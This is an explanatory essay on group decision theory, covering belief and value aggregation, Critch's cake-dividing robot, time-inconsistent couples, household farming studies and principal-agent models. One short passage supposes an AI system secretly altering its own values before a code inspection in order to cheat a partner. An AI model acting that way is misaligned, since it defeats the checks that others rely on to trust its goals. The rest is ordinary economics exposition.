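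*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that a group must take its beliefs from a dictator if four conditions hold: its beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, its values depend only on their values, it adopts any belief they all share, and its decisions are always Pareto-optimal.

Philippe Mongin reached a similar conclusion in 1995 from different assumptions, and restated it informally in an essay he wrote two years later, *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015). The essay considers an observer who must maximise expected utility and follow the members' unanimous preferences. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, one member dictates the observer's probabilities or utilities. The requirements contradict each other if the observer must also be indifferent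 whenever all the members are, and side with any member who has a preference when the others are indifferent.

Allowing the group a looser kind of rationality doesn't help much. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to groups that need not maximize expected utility. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) drops completeness, so groups can leave some options unranked. But if such a group must follow unanimous preferences, and may rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does, it can respect all its members only if they share a single set of probabilities.

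### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin himself responds by rejecting the Pareto condition. He describes a poor country with old crafts and a peaceful way of life, where everyone wants a bridge to its rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens dislike the old ways and expect the bridge to end them by bringing in a large influx of foreign goods. The others love the old ways and expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. Mongin thinks the international organisation paying for the bridge should not treat the citizens' agreement, which he calls *spurious unanimity*, as a reason to build it.

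He argues that the organisation needs a reason to prefer the bridge, and a bare preference isn't one. It has to look at the citizens' reasons, which conflict. That conflict isn't a reason against the bridge either. The bakery bet has the same structure. Alice wants it because she expects the tram stop, and Bob wants it because he doesn't.

Gilboa and colleagues give another example. Two gentlemen agree to a duel, and each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5. Each prefers to fight because he is at least 85% sure of winning, but they can't both be right. Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto condition only to options for which everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. They prove that a composite meets this weaker condition exactly when its utilities and its probabilities are each a weighted sum of its members'. With equal weights, the duel has an expected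 utility of −2.

So averaging beliefs and values separately is possible after all, if the composite may overrule some unanimous preferences. But averaging beliefs has problems of its own. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it secretly and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white, and both people say there is a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Only a person who has drawn a white ball would give this answer, so both balls were white and the total is certainly even. Yet the average of their answers is 10%. If the two heard each other's answers, they would work out that the total is even.

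Averaging can also make a group abandon its plans. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows this with a duel in which the second man doesn't mind dying. The pair's average utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. There are three possibilities:

| | First man is stronger and wins | Second man is stronger and wins | Second man has a better weapon and wins |
|---|---|---|---|
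| **First man's probabilities** | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Second man's probabilities** | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| **Average** | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

On these averages the duel has an expected utility of −0.75, so the pair should not fight. If they learn that the second man does not have a better weapon, updating the averaged probabilities gives the first man a 0.5/0.6 chance of winning, or about 83%. The duel's expected utility is then about 0.08, so the pair should plan to fight if they learn this. But if each man updates his own probabilities and the pair averages the results, the first man's chance is only 72% and the expected utility is −0.19. The pair then abandons its plan after learning the very thing that was supposed to make them fight, which violates time consistency.

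The solution is to combine beliefs by multiplication. For two people with equal weights, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to one. The group then gets the same result whether it updates before or after combining. In the example, the first man's chance comes to about 80% either way, and the duel is worth about 0.01. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions and with at least three possibilities, a group can maximise expected utility and update correctly only by combining values with a weighted sum and beliefs with this *geometric* average. However, if any member with a positive weight considers something impossible, the group must too. The group also still overrules the two men, who both wanted to fight from the start.

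### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

Alice and Bob own the firm and may not accept being overruled. Each could set up a rival bakery if the joint one won't place the bets they want. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties choosing a policy for a machine that will act for both of them, and asks which policies are Pareto-optimal when each party judges by their own beliefs.

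In the main example, which also appears in Critch and Russell's (2017) version, *Servant of Many Masters*, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is again worth 20 to each, and a whole cake is worth 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, they get 20 each. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

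A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot give both partners an expected 27. Depending on the weights, it will split the cake or favour the same partner whatever the colour. Even if two choices tie, at least one partner expects less than 27.

The robot should multiply each partner's starting weight by the probability that partner gave to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 20. If Alice gave a second observation a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, her weight would become 81 times his. The robot must also use each partner's own beliefs to judge what is good for that partner. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it follows this pattern for some pair of starting weights. If Alice and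 Bob have the same beliefs, the multipliers are always equal, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

The robot therefore has no fixed utility function for cake, because who should get the cake depends on who predicted the colour better. This is how it avoids Mongin's impossibility result. Mathematically, it behaves like an agent that doesn't know whether Alice or Bob has both the true beliefs and the right utility function to maximise. In that loose sense it is a coherent expected utility maximiser, but Critch calls the hidden fact about who is right a fiction and notes that mixing facts and values like this is often considered a mistake.

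Mongin could call the partners' agreement to this policy spurious, because for any single probability that the cake is red, betting gives them a total of 30 and splitting gives them 40. This seems a good objection to a government that would impose such bets on its citizens, but it is less persuasive against two owners who are free to walk away. Critch and Russell have in mind nations that might race to build competing AI systems if sharing one looks unattractive.

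The result also assumes that the partners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. As Mongin notes, Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly disagree in this way, so Alice and Bob must have started from different ones. If Bob has simply seen the recipe, Alice should learn from him and not bet against him. Critch adds that Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, which a policy of serving only Alice would meet, and that the parties may lie about their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do alone. Nor do the partners have much reason to honour the arrangement once they have lost their bets. (Weights can also shift because one party is more impatient, which matters for married couples.)

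### Coalitions as procedures

The problem of lying is the starting point for *coalitional agency*, a 2025 proposal to model agents as coalitions of parts that compete and cooperate. Alice has to ask Bob what his utilities are, and he can gain by exaggerating. If he triples his numbers, half a cake counts as 60 for him and a whole one as 90. Splitting the cake then gives a total of 80, which is less than 90, so the firm gives it all to Bob.

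A procedure is *incentive-compatible* if each participant does best by following it honestly, and advocates of coalitional agency think that coalitions should be modelled as procedures of this kind. A familiar example is that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses. If Alice doesn't know Bob's tastes, she can protect herself by cutting two pieces that she values equally. Bob takes the one he prefers, and each of them gets what they consider at least half. (Strictly, honesty isn't always Alice's best policy. If she knows that Bob loves icing, she can cut a small piece with most of the icing and keep the large one.)

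A firm will face decisions its founders never thought of, so Alice and Bob cannot bargain over every outcome in advance, but they could bargain over procedures. Alice might decide on recipes and Bob on staff, or they might toss a coin to see who decides. In a more ambitious version, the parts of a coalition trade on a prediction market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. The market's prices would serve as the coalition's beliefs and the vote results as its goals. Advocates conjecture that expected utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often end up with something like this. They see Critch's result as encouraging, because under it, too, parts that predict well gain more power.

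Critics reply that sensible partners would end up with a weighted sum anyway. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better for one partner without being worse for the other. If the partners share beliefs, every such policy maximises some weighted sum, perhaps after a coin toss to choose between several maximising policies. Giving the whole cake to one partner may not be a problem either. If each extra slice is worth the same to Alice, she should welcome a rule that gives the cake to whichever partner is cheaper to supply, since she gets all of it half the time and the firm saves money.

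Advocates answer that such a rule encourages each partner to lie about costs, and that a partner who learns they will get no cake has a reason to leave. Bob could put Alice in charge of everything if she agrees to count his utility, but she may stop counting it once she has the power. Partners who each keep some control will sometimes work against each other, but they may accept this because it means they don't have to trust each other.

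Two AI systems might avoid this problem by jointly building a successor whose code both have checked and handing over their resources to it. That could work for programs with an explicit utility function, but it is much harder for neural networks, whose goals are difficult to read. Checking would still leave some incentive to cheat, because a system could alter itself before the inspection to value cake three times as much.

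Another objection is that incentive compatibility rules out very little. By a standard result in economics called the *revelation principle*, any procedure in which people act strategically has an equivalent in which they report their real preferences and the procedure carries out their strategies for them. On this view, a group resembles a single agent to the extent that its outcomes are close to Pareto-optimal, and an ideal competitive market can reach Pareto-optimal outcomes without anyone reporting their utilities.

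Critics also worry that coalitions are hard to predict, which matters to anyone who wants to build an AI system with stable goals. An outsider who knows a firm's probabilities, utilities and weights can work out what it will do in a new situation. But if they know only that Alice is in charge of recipes and Bob of staff, they have to predict what each partner will decide.

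## Married couples: plans that reverse and income that is lost

Two people who agree about what is good and how likely it is can still disagree about how long to wait for it, and married couples often have reason to. Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) cites an estimate by the economist Martin Browning that, in Canada, the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50% longer than his. She therefore has more reason to save. When spouses control separate fields or bank accounts, they can lose income that both would have liked to have.

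### Ten units today or fifteen tomorrow

Economists measure impatience with a *discount factor*, the number by which a person multiplies the value of a reward for each day of waiting. Jackson and Yariv imagine a couple called Constantine and Patience. His discount factor is 0.5 and hers is 0.8, so 15 units of utility tomorrow are worth 7.5 to him today and 12 to her. Offered 10 units today instead, he would take them and she would wait. Postponing both rewards by the same number of days reduces their values in the same proportion for each partner, so neither would change their choice.

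The partners enjoy each reward together, like a holiday, and they choose by adding up their utilities. Ten units today give a total of 20, and 15 units tomorrow give 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If they instead plan a day ahead, choosing between 10 units tomorrow and 15 the day after, the 10 units are worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the 15 units are worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait. The next day they face the original choice and take the 10, reversing their plan even though neither has learned anything new.

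Waiting an extra day to get 15 units instead of 10 is worthwhile if one's daily discount factor is above two thirds. The couple's joint discount factor for the first day is 0.65, the average of the partners' own factors, which is just too low. For the second day it is 0.89/1.3, or about 0.68, which is just high enough, and for later days it rises towards 0.8. This is because Constantine hardly cares about distant rewards, so plans about them mostly follow Patience's wishes.

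Economists call this combination of impatience about today and patience about later *present bias*. If people with the same tastes but different discount factors decide by a weighted sum of their utilities, they will always have it, provided at least two of them with different discount factors have positive weight. (Individuals often show the same pattern, perhaps because a single mind is also a composite.)

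### Why a compromise doesn't help

The couple could instead use a single discount factor of 0.65 for every day. Their plans would then never reverse, but they would turn down some changes that both of them want. Suppose they can have 42 more units today and 100 more the day after tomorrow if they give up 130 tomorrow. Constantine values this at 42 − 65 + 25 = 2, and Patience values it at 42 − 104 + 64 = 2. With a discount factor of 0.65, the couple values it at 42 − 84.5 + 42.25 = −0.25 and refuses. The early gain matters more to Constantine and the late gain matters more to Patience, but the shared factor gives too much weight to the loss in between.

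Jackson and Yariv use changes of this kind to prove a general theorem. If a group ranks streams of shared consumption by a smooth utility function, prefers one stream to another whenever all its members do, and is time-consistent, then it must use the discount factor of one of its members. When no two members have the same discount factor, that member is a dictator. The theorem applies to each couple separately, and different couples may have different dictators, whereas Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for every possible set of preferences. Jackson and Yariv's result requires more than two dates. With only two, there can be no loss in the middle, and a couple with the same tastes can safely use an average of their discount factors.

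Voting doesn't solve the problem in larger households. The person with the middle discount factor may not decide the outcome the way the middle voter does in Black's theorem. Suppose three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 compare their current plan with two alternatives. Plan A adds 1 unit today, takes away 6 tomorrow and adds 6 the day after. Plan B adds 2, takes away 6 and adds 3 on the same days. The table gives the value of each plan to each person, compared with the current one.

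| Discount factor | Current plan | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **0.5** | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Plan A beats the current plan 2–1, Plan B beats Plan A 2–1, and the current plan beats Plan B 2–1. If people can propose any plan, majority voting always leads to cycles like this unless a majority share the same discount factor.

### Letting the impatient partner's weight shrink

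Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that couples can be time-consistent without a dictator. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines two other properties, stationarity and time invariance. Stationarity means that postponing two options equally never changes how the couple ranks them today. Time invariance means that the couple judges the future by the same rule on every date, counting delays from that date. Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third.

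Constantine and Patience cannot have stationary preferences as a couple if both partners' preferences count. They would choose 10 units today over 15 tomorrow, but not 10 units tomorrow over 15 the day after. They must therefore give up either time consistency or time invariance, and Millner and Heal suggest giving up time invariance.

To do this, the couple multiplies each partner's weight by that partner's discount factor each day, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If both start at 0.5, the products after one day are 0.25 for Constantine and 0.40 for Patience, which rescale to about 0.385 and 0.615. The 10 units are then worth 10, and waiting a day for 15 is worth 15 × (0.385 × 0.5 + 0.615 × 0.8), or about 10.27, so the couple waits, as planned. Millner and Heal prove that if a couple maximises a weighted sum, only weights of this form make it time-consistent. Critch's cake-dividing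 robot adjusts its weights similarly, but multiplies them by the probabilities each partner gave to what the robot observed.

Keeping the plan consistent reduces Constantine's weight to about 9% after five days and to less than 1% after ten. His discount factor is unusually low, but the effect is noticeable with more realistic numbers. If two spouses have yearly discount factors of 0.95 and 0.97 and start with equal weights, the more impatient spouse's weight falls to about 35% after thirty years.

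When partners can consume separately, the impatient one spends more at first and less later. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) reviews models in which people live forever and differ only in patience. In these models, every Pareto-optimal arrangement that gives both partners some weight has the impatient partner's consumption eventually shrinking towards zero, however small the difference in patience.

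Millner and Heal argue that this can be fair. In their example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday, and a planner gives them half each. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who came back then would treat the sisters as having equal claims and give some of Bertha's money to Ada, although most people would think Ada has had her share.

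This defence works less well for Constantine, whose weight has fallen by the second day even though he has had no reward. He cannot spend his half early, because the partners share whatever they choose. In return he got only an equal say in the original plan. The twins' inheritance also gave them an obvious starting date. A couple might count from their wedding, but if they reset their weights to equal when they retire, their plans can reverse again.

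The couple could also keep equal weights and prepare for the reversals. They could make the original plan binding, for example by paying for a holiday they can't cancel, or choose the best plan they will stick to. Pakhnin reports a result by Drugeon and Wigniolle about a planner who takes the second approach for people with equal weights and the same tastes, who consume separately. On each date, everyone consumes the same amount as everyone else, so the impatient partner is not left with nothing. But this is a Pareto failure, because both partners would gain if the impatient one had a little more now and the patient one a little more later.

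### Do groups reverse their plans in practice?

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) had 60 subjects at a laboratory in Los Angeles act as planners. Each made 38 choices on behalf of groups of three, and each subject's pay depended on choices that other subjects had made. The experimenters assigned discount factors to the group members and showed the planners what each option was worth to each member after discounting, so nobody had to wait for a reward.

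In one choice, the planner could give the group 105 units at once or 160 a period later. The early reward was worth 105 to each of two members with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, while the late one was worth 32 to the first and 144 to the second. When both rewards came a period later, the early one was worth 21 and 95 and the late one 6 and 130. The third member got the same amount whatever the planner chose. A planner who adds up the members' discounted values therefore takes the early reward when it is available at once, but the late one when both are delayed.

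Over several pairs of choices like this, 75% of the subjects were present-biased and only one was consistent. Just under a third seemed to care only about the total, and the others also disliked inequality.

Millner and Heal object that this did not test time consistency. To test it, the experimenters would have had to let the first period pass, pay out the first rewards and then ask the planners whether they still wanted the rest of their plan. The objection seems right. The experiment shows that people who try to take account of everyone's preferences don't have stationary preferences, but it doesn't show anyone making a plan and later abandoning it.

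Real households may adjust their weights. Adams and colleagues analysed household consumption data in 2014. Millner and Heal read the results as strongly rejecting a model in which households are time-consistent with fixed weights, and as giving considerable support to one in which the weights shift as consistency requires.

In *Fickle groups*, Chaudhry and Hussain (2024) asked 425 female community health workers in Pakistan to divide household visits between two working days a week apart. The workers chose twice, a week before the first day and again on the day itself, both alone and in randomly formed pairs. When they chose on the day, individuals assigned about 9% fewer visits to it than they had planned, and pairs assigned about 13% fewer. A pair's present bias depended mostly on its more present-biased member, though differences between the two members' discount rates also mattered.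 Since the workers also put off visits when they chose alone, combining their preferences can explain only part of why the pairs did so.

These pairs were colleagues, not spouses. In rural Malawi, Giné, Goldberg and colleagues (2016) let people revise earlier decisions about when to receive money. Those who moved money towards the present tended to be present-biased themselves, but there was little evidence that these changes were related to their spouses' preferences. So far, the mathematical argument that couples will reverse their plans is much stronger than the evidence that being in a couple makes people do so.

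### Three models of a household

Constantine and Patience make every decision together. In many households, each spouse controls some of the land or money, and economists disagree about whether such couples still avoid waste.

In the *unitary model*, a household maximises a single utility function, either because its members all want the same things or because one of them decides everything. Governments that rely on this model can make expensive mistakes. *Decision-Making in Complex Households* (Rangel and Thomas, 2020) describes a project in the Gambia that was meant to help women by raising the productivity of rice, which women traditionally grew. Once rice became a cash crop, men took over growing and selling it, and apparently kept the money.

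The economist Pierre-André Chiappori developed the *collective model*, in which spouses want different things but always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. The model doesn't specify how they bargain. In effect, the household maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and each member's weight depends on their bargaining power, which can be affected by factors such as how much land they would keep if the couple separated.

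In *non-cooperative models*, each spouse does what is best for themselves given what the other is doing, as Ana and Bea do at their lake, so the outcome may be a Pareto failure. Spouses have a better chance of avoiding this than most players of such games, because they know a lot about each other and expect to stay together for years, so each has time to reward or punish what the other does.

To help tell the models apart, researchers can observe how a household's spending changes when money or land moves from one spouse to the other while the total budget stays the same. They can also observe how the household divides its labour and fertiliser between the spouses' fields.

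| | Spending after a transfer between spouses | Yields on similar plots with the same crop |
|---|---|---|
| **Unitary** | Does not change | Equal |
| **Collective** | Changes in fixed proportions | Equal |
| **Non-cooperative** | Can change in any pattern | Can differ |

The proportions are fixed because, in the collective model, a transfer affects spending only by changing the spouses' weights. Suppose that when a wife owns an extra hectare, the household spends 20 more on school fees and 10 less on tobacco. Anything else that shifts the weights must then change spending on these two items in the same ratio. If an extra hectare for the husband reduces spending on school fees by 10, it must increase spending on tobacco by 5. If it increases tobacco spending by 8 instead, the couple isn't reaching a Pareto-optimal outcome, or someone else in the household also has a say.

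Most studies of spending, including those using data from Canada and Taiwan, reject the unitary model but not the collective one. The best-known evidence against the collective model comes from studies of farming.

### Plots in Burkina Faso

Suppose a husband and wife have identical plots of millet, and the number of sacks each plot yields is the square root of the hours worked on it. If 49 hours go into his plot and 1 hour into hers, they harvest 7 + 1 = 8 sacks. With 25 hours on each plot, they would harvest 5 + 5 = 10. If she then gave him 3 of her sacks, he would have 8 and she would have 2, one more each than before. A couple that reaches Pareto-optimal outcomes would therefore never divide the work 49 to 1, whatever the partners think of each other.

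In *Gender, Agricultural Production, and the Theory of the Household*, Udry (1996) looked for this kind of waste using a survey of 150 households in six villages in Burkina Faso, where husbands, wives and other relatives each farm their own plots. Interviewers visited about every ten days during the 1981–83 seasons and recorded work, inputs and harvests on 4,655 plots. More than half the time, the head of a household and at least one of his wives grew the same crop in the same year. Udry could therefore compare plots of the same crop within one household and season, adjusting for size, soil type, slope and location.

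The women's yields were lower than the men's by about 30% of the average yield. Women's plots received much less work from the household's men and somewhat less from its children, and virtually all the manure went to the men's plots. Extra manure does less good the more a plot already has, so moving some to the women's plots would have increased the household's harvest. Udry estimates that moving labour and fertiliser between the plots would have raised output of the crops concerned by 5.89% on average. *Gender Differentials in Farm Productivity*, a related paper by Alderman, Hoddinott and colleagues, including Udry, puts the possible gain at 10 to 20%.

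Udry considered several other explanations for the gap. On the measures he had, women's land was as good as men's or better. The gap remained on plots within 100 metres of home, so it did not arise just because men avoided walking to distant fields. His estimates gave no clear sign that women used different farming methods. The pattern did not hold throughout Burkina Faso, as there was no significant gap in the Sahel, the poorest of the three regions.

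The households wasted less than the villages did, so spouses apparently shared more than neighbours did. Moving inputs between different households' plots would have raised a village's output by 13% on average. Hardly anyone in these villages hired labour or rented land, so a family with many workers and little land could not easily trade with one that had the opposite problem.

Udry suggests that a couple may give up 6% of its harvest because the woman's land is part of the marriage bargain and guarantees her a certain income. Her husband could take over a plot, farm it more intensively and promise her more than she earns from it now, but she would have to trust him to pay. He could avoid this problem by giving her a financial asset that paid as much as the plot, but no such asset was available.

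### Are the plots really alike?

Rangel and Thomas repeated the comparison with a 2014 survey of farm households in Burkina Faso and again found that women's plots were less productive. But plots belonging to a single farmer also failed the same test. If the test were reliable, individual farmers would be wasting their own labour and fertiliser too, even though one person has no conflict of interest over how to divide them. Rangel and Thomas think it more likely that plots differ in ways that farmers know about and surveys don't record.

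In Ghana, for example, women more often farm community land, which they can lose if they leave it unused. They therefore rest the soil less often, and it becomes less fertile. Similar differences may affect comparisons between farms. *Heterogeneity, Measurement Error, and Misallocation* (Gollin and Udry, 2021) finds that measurement error and unrecorded differences between farms explain up to 90% of the variation in measured productivity in Tanzania and Uganda, so the gains from moving land between farmers there may be fairly small.

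Rangel and Thomas then studied what the same Burkinabe households consumed, and found no evidence against Pareto-optimality. The spending of monogamous couples without adult sons at home fitted a model with two decision-makers. The spending of larger households, including those of men with several wives, fitted a model with up to three. Dauphin and colleagues had studied the spending of about 500 households in one province and reached the opposite conclusion. Rangel and Thomas object that Dauphin's team measured bargaining power by each person's earnings, which depend partly on how much that person chooses to work.

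Hidden differences between plots could explain Udry's result only if women's land were consistently worse. Udry himself pointed out that a suitor might offer his future wife land that looks good but has faults only he knows about. Such faults don't explain the distribution of manure as easily, unless manure does very little good on women's plots. The tests of spending can't rule out waste in the fields, because they examine how a household divides the budget it has. A couple could grow less millet than their land and labor allow and still divide it efficiently.

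Gender and marriage may not be the main causes of the gap. In Udry's data, male heads of household also had higher yields than the other men in their families, who were mostly their sons. The difference was about 18% of the average yield. His figures for the heads included the communal plots that feed the whole household, because the survey didn't separate these from the heads' own plots. Kazianga and Wahhaj (2015) note that social norms govern how much family members work on such plots and what happens to the proceeds. Relatives may therefore work harder on the head's land, expecting to eat what it produces. Nikiema and Bitibale (2024), in *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice*, still describe the causes of the gender gap as unresolved.

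### Hiding money from a spouse

Experiments with money avoid the problem of soil because the researcher knows exactly what each choice is worth. In an experiment that Nava Ashraf published in 2009, married people in the Philippines decided what to do with a sum of money. When their choices were private, men tended to put the money into their own accounts. When their wives would find out what they chose, they tended to commit it to spending for their own benefit, which put it out of their wives' reach. When the couple had to discuss the decision first, the men tended to put it into their wives' accounts. The effect was strongest among men whose wives controlled the household's savings, and women whose husbands controlled the savings behaved the same way.

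If these couples had already been bargaining efficiently with full information, it should have made little difference who was watching. Simply making the choices visible didn't lead the men to share, and only the discussion did. Alistair Munro's survey of experiments with couples also includes cases in which spouses pass up options that would give them more money in total. (Firms have a similar problem with employees whose effort they can't observe, and try to solve it with contracts.)

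## The firm: owners, managers and workers with different aims

Spouses can usually see much of what the other does, but the shareholders of a large company may never meet the people who run it. Adam Smith warned in 1776 that directors who manage other people's money won't watch over it as anxiously as business partners watch over their own.

Economists study this problem with the *principal-agent model*. A *principal* hands over some decisions to an *agent*, who is paid to act on the principal's behalf but has their own goals. ("Agent" here means a representative, as in "estate agent".) Shareholders are the principals of a chief executive, who is the principal of the department heads, and so on down to the shop floor. The same model applies to people who delegate work to AI agents.

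### Hidden actions and hidden information

Suppose Olga owns a furniture company and hires Rafael to sell its chairs. She can see how many he sells, but after a bad month she can't tell whether he was lazy or unlucky. This is a problem of *hidden action*, or *moral hazard*.

An agent may also have *hidden information*, facts the principal needs for a decision. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls his first job, as a planner at a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. He had to collect data for a computer model that headquarters would use to decide where to invest. People at the factories wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded, and he came to doubt the data so much that he suggested abandoning the model.

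*Adverse selection* can occur when agents have private information before they sign a contract. Suppose half the carpenters in town can earn €4,000 a month working for themselves and the other half, who are better, can earn €6,000. Olga can't tell them apart, so she offers the average, €5,000, and only the worse carpenters apply.

### The owner's new office

Olga is the sole owner of a company and would like a grander office. It would cost the company €10,000 and is worth €7,000 to her, so she does without it. Then she sells 40% of the shares but goes on running the company. Her share of the bill would now be only €6,000, so she orders the office.

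Buyers who foresee this will pay €4,000 less for their shares. Olga therefore loses €4,000 on the sale and €6,000 on the shares she keeps, in exchange for an office worth €7,000 to her. She would be €3,000 better off if she could convincingly promise not to build it. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, prove more generally that if buyers correctly anticipate how the owner will behave, the owner bears the whole fall in the company's value.

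They divide the costs of delegation into three. *Monitoring costs* are what the principal spends to watch and restrain the agent. *Bonding costs* are what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour, for example by paying for an independent audit. The *residual loss* is the harm that remains after both. If an auditor could prevent the new office for €1,000, Olga would want one. She would bear the fee whoever paid it, because buyers would offer that much less for the shares. If the auditor charged €4,000, she would do better to build the office and accept the loss.

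A manager with a small stake in the company also has less reason to look for new business or learn about a new technology. Jensen and Meckling think the company may lose far more this way than through spending on offices.

### Paying for results

Olga could pay Rafael a commission. Suppose his sales equal his effort, *a*, plus a random amount that averages zero, and his effort costs him *a*²/2. The surplus is average sales minus the cost of effort, or *a* − *a*²/2. A little extra effort adds 1 per unit to average sales and *a* per unit to his cost, so the surplus is largest when *a* = 1, where it equals 0.5.

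With a commission rate of *c*, Rafael chooses an effort of *c*. A rate of 1 would therefore give him the right incentive, and he could pay Olga a fixed fee so that she gained too. But Rafael dislikes risk, and he would then bear all of it. In the model Holmström uses, the risk costs him *kc*²/2, where *k* increases with his dislike of risk and with how much his sales depend on luck. The surplus is then *c* − *c*²/2 − *kc*²/2, which is highest when *c* = 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 1, the best commission rate is a half, which gives a surplus of 0.25, while a rate of 1 would leave no surplus.

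Olga can work out in advance how hard Rafael will work at any given rate. She therefore learns nothing new about his effort from a bad month, yet she pays him less after one. Holmström finds it surprising that the best contract looks as if the principal were inferring effort from the results, when the principal already knows it. Olga has to commit to penalties for bad luck, because Rafael would work less hard if he expected her to relent.

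### Workers who share what they produce

Workers who have no boss and share everything they make can still put in too little effort. Suppose *n* of them split their output equally, output is the sum of their efforts, and effort *a* again costs a worker *a*²/2. They would be best off if each chose an effort of 1. But a worker who produces one more unit keeps only 1/*n* of it, so each chooses an effort of 1/*n*.

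| Workers | Effort of each | Total surplus | Surplus if each chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| **10** | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 |

Total output stays at 1 however many workers join. Each of the ten gets 0.095 when each could have had 0.5, so this is a Pareto failure like Ana and Bea's overfishing. Unequal shares make the outcome worse. A worker would choose an effort of 1 only if they kept everything they added to output, and the workers can't all do that.

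More complicated rules, such as a bonus for reaching a target, also fail if the workers can observe only total output and always share out all of it. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström proved that under these conditions no rule can make the best efforts an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing their own effort alone. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) gives a proof that is easy to follow with two workers. Suppose both choose 1, so output is 2. If one of them cuts their effort to 0.9, output falls to 1.9 and they save 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095. To deter this, the rule must reduce the slacker's pay by at least 0.095. Nobody knows who slacked, so it must reduce both workers' pay by at least that much, or 0.19 in total. But the workers share out all the output, which has fallen by only 0.1, so their total pay also falls by only 0.1.

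The solution is to let some of the output go to someone other than the workers. Suppose each worker gets 0.9 if output reaches 2, and nothing if it falls short. If one worker chooses 1, the other can choose 1 as well and gain 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, or do less and get nothing. The two workers could agree to destroy whatever they produced if they missed the target, but if they then produced 1.9, both would rather share it. An outside owner with a right to the 1.9 would not let them, so a firm has a reason to have an owner even if the owner never watches anybody work.

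This arrangement has its own weaknesses. Both workers may do nothing if each expects the other to do nothing, because reaching the target alone would cost a worker 2 and pay only 0.9. The owner is also better off when the team narrowly misses the target. In a normal month the owner keeps 0.2, but by secretly paying one worker 0.81 to ease off slightly, the owner could keep 1.9 − 0.81 = 1.09.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that Holmström's remedy does not always work for workers who dislike risk, but that their dislike of risk makes it possible to motivate some teams without an outsider. Under what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, if output is low, every worker but one is punished, and the one spared collects what the others lose. The team still shares out all its output, but if nobody knows in advance who will be spared, every worker fears the gamble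 that low output would bring.

Workers who expect to stay together for years can also punish a slacker later. But *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) points out that the simple remedies are meant for teams whose only problem is hidden effort. In a three-week cycling race, each rider also has private information about their own fitness. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that on a day when he was strong, his managers had made the team work for an unwell teammate who was contending for the overall title.

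### Getting what one pays for

Rafael's job includes selling chairs and looking after the customers who buy them. Olga can count his sales exactly, but she has no good measure of how he treats customers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) examine jobs like this, in which spending time on one task leaves less for another.

If Olga pays a commission on sales and nothing for customer care, Rafael will spend all his time selling. If she pays a fixed wage, he has no reason to prefer either task and may as well divide his time as she asks. So when customer care is essential and she can't measure it at all, a fixed wage is best, even though she can measure sales perfectly. This assumes that Rafael will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If she can measure customer care roughly, she can reward both tasks, but only at the same modest rate.

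Olga might also divide the job. Holmström and Milgrom find that a firm should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. They think their theory helps explain why a magazine may pay freelancers by the word but its own reporters a fixed wage. They think it also helps explain why franchise owners face strong incentives while the managers of identical company-owned shops get no incentive pay.

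Their main example in 1991 was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would discourage teaching anything the tests left out. Holmström reports a worse case, in which investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools in Atlanta, and 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

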